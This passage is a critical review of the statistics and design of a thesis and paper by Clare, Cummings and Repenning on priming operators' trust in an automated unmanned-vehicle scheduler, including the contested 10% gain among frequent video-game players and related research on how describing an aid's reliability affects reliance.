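With the delay, coverage was higher (65.1% compared with 60.8%), and the vehicles kept track of found targets for less of the time (85.8% compared with 90.0%). The thesis reports neither difference as significant (p = 0.486 and 0.968), but these p-values do not fit the published averages and standard deviations. A simple comparison of each person's two missions would give a p-value of about 0.03 or less for tracking, however closely the results of the two missions were related. The difference in coverage would also be significant unless people who did well in one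 mission tended strongly to do badly in the other.

The discrepancy probably arose because the analysis adjusted for participants' scores on a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own learning. Depending on how the software handles such a score, it may test the effect of the delay for a hypothetical participant who scored zero, even though the lowest actual score was 141.

If both differences are real, operators with the delay covered more ground but tracked targets less well. But the delay may not have been the cause. The two missions used different scenarios, and Clare describes varying whether the delay came in the first or second mission, but does not describe varying which scenario it was paired with. The thesis also leaves response times out of this comparison because the chat messages differed between the two missions. If the delay always came with the same scenario, that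 scenario's targets might have been harder to track or relabel, and the delay itself might have had no effect.

### The 10% gain among frequent players

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, report that system performance was 10% higher when frequent video-game players were primed to trust the scheduler less than when they were primed to trust it more. They conclude that priming had "a substantial impact on system performance". The 10% result, which received the most attention, concerns only the participants who often played video games.

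According to the thesis, 18 of the 48 participants played at least once a week. Five of those 18 had read the unfavourable quotations and six the favourable ones, so the 10% figure comes from comparing five people with six. Average coverage was 66.0% for the five and 59.6% for the six, a difference of 6.4 percentage points.

That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), even though the test counted 22 missions rather than 11 people. If each person counted once, the p-value would be about 0.13 to 0.26, depending on how similar a person's two missions were. A replication would need roughly 22 to 30 frequent players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

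The results for the other participants were in the opposite direction. The averages in the second row are calculated from the published figures for all participants and for the players.

| Participants | Favourable quotations | Unfavourable quotations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent players | 59.6% | 66.0% | +6.4 points |
| Everyone else | 64.1% | 61.5% | −2.6 points |
| All | 62.4% | 62.9% | +0.5 points |

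If the quotations helped frequent players, they may have slightly hindered everyone else. A simpler explanation is that the quotations didn't affect coverage in either group, and the differences are due to chance in small samples.

The original predictions applied to all operators and didn't mention video games. Clare analysed video game players separately after finding that they needed less time to operate the system and that more of them had seen the low reference line. Both are sensible reasons, but dividing participants after the fact makes a chance finding more likely. The thesis also presents the players' results as support for the model because its predictions fall within one standard error of them. The prediction for unfavourable quotations was 2.6 points too high but still met this standard, because the standard error is about 2.7 points even if all ten missions are independent.

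The uneven split between the reference lines does not seem to explain the gain. Four of the five players with unfavourable quotations saw the low line, as did four of the six with favourable ones. When Clare compared only those eight people, the difference in coverage became significant (p = 0.046). But this test again counts two missions per person and has only four people in each group.

The players' behaviour provides stronger support. Those with unfavourable quotations requested new schedules more often (p = 0.015) and created more search tasks (p = 0.036). They also clicked the mouse an average of 381 times per mission, compared with 277 for players with favourable quotations. Operators behaved the same way in the high-coverage missions of the 2012 experiment, so the result at least fits the proposed explanation. The quotations changed the other participants' trust but not their behaviour.

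Lower trust could explain the extra activity, but so could advice in the passages. The favourable passage included the comment about usually accepting the scheduler's plan, and players may have followed that example. Readers of the unfavourable passage knew to look for tasks the scheduler had left out. A passage that criticised the scheduler without such hints would help separate the effect of trust from that of advice.

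The claim that players tend to overtrust automation is also weaker than it sounds. Players reported more trust at the start of the missions, and people who played more often tended to rate their trust higher (a correlation of 0.216). But the correlation between playing and area coverage was practically zero (0.008), and people who played more also kept track of targets for longer and were less busy. Since their results were equally good, it isn't clear that they trusted the automation too much.

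It is also unclear whether lowering players' trust would be safe. Mistaken attacks occurred in fourteen missions, five of which were run by players. The thesis reports no significant effect of the quotations on players' mistakes (p = 0.411), but that test included only those five missions, so it was very unlikely to detect an effect.

### Describing an aid's reliability

Other researchers have changed expectations by varying how they describe a decision aid's reliability. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma performed a visual detection task. The researchers examined how the perceived usefulness of an automated aid affected reliance on it, and compared reliance on automated aids with reliance on other people.

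Clare describes the method used in this work and in a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues. Some participants were told that the aid usually made about half as many errors as most people, and others that it usually made about 10 errors in 200 trials. The wording subtly influenced how much they relied on the aid.

Both descriptions can be true of the same aid. If most people make 20 errors in 200 trials, an aid that makes 10 makes half as many. People deciding whether to rely on the aid need to know how it compares with working alone. The first description includes that comparison, but the second gives only the number of errors, which can make a useful aid look unreliable.

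Detection experiments can measure appropriate reliance better than Clare's OPS-USERS experiment could. In each detection trial, a target is either present or absent, so researchers can count how often people follow the aid when it is right and when it is wrong. Clare's experiment has no such count for schedules, so it can show that priming changed stated trust but not whether people became better at telling good plans from bad ones.

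A 2008 study by Rice and colleagues, which the thesis also summarises, did find better performance after positive priming. Participants who had seen positive images of automation identified targets faster and more accurately than those who had seen negative ones. But the automated aid in that study was always right, so trusting it more could only help. With a scheduler that can be wrong, the same increase in trust could lead operators to accept more bad plans.

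In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues described earlier, participants learned the software's actual reliability before each block of missions. Designers could similarly tell operators which kinds of plans a scheduler handles well. This would be more specific than favourable or unfavourable comments, which encourage the same level of trust in everything the scheduler does.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 48-person experiment, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have primed the operators of a vehicle scheduler in this way. Clare, Cummings and Repenning suggest repeating the priming throughout a mission because its effects fade. Nobody seems to have tested that either. If the unfavourable quotations caused the mistaken attacks, repeating them could cause more.
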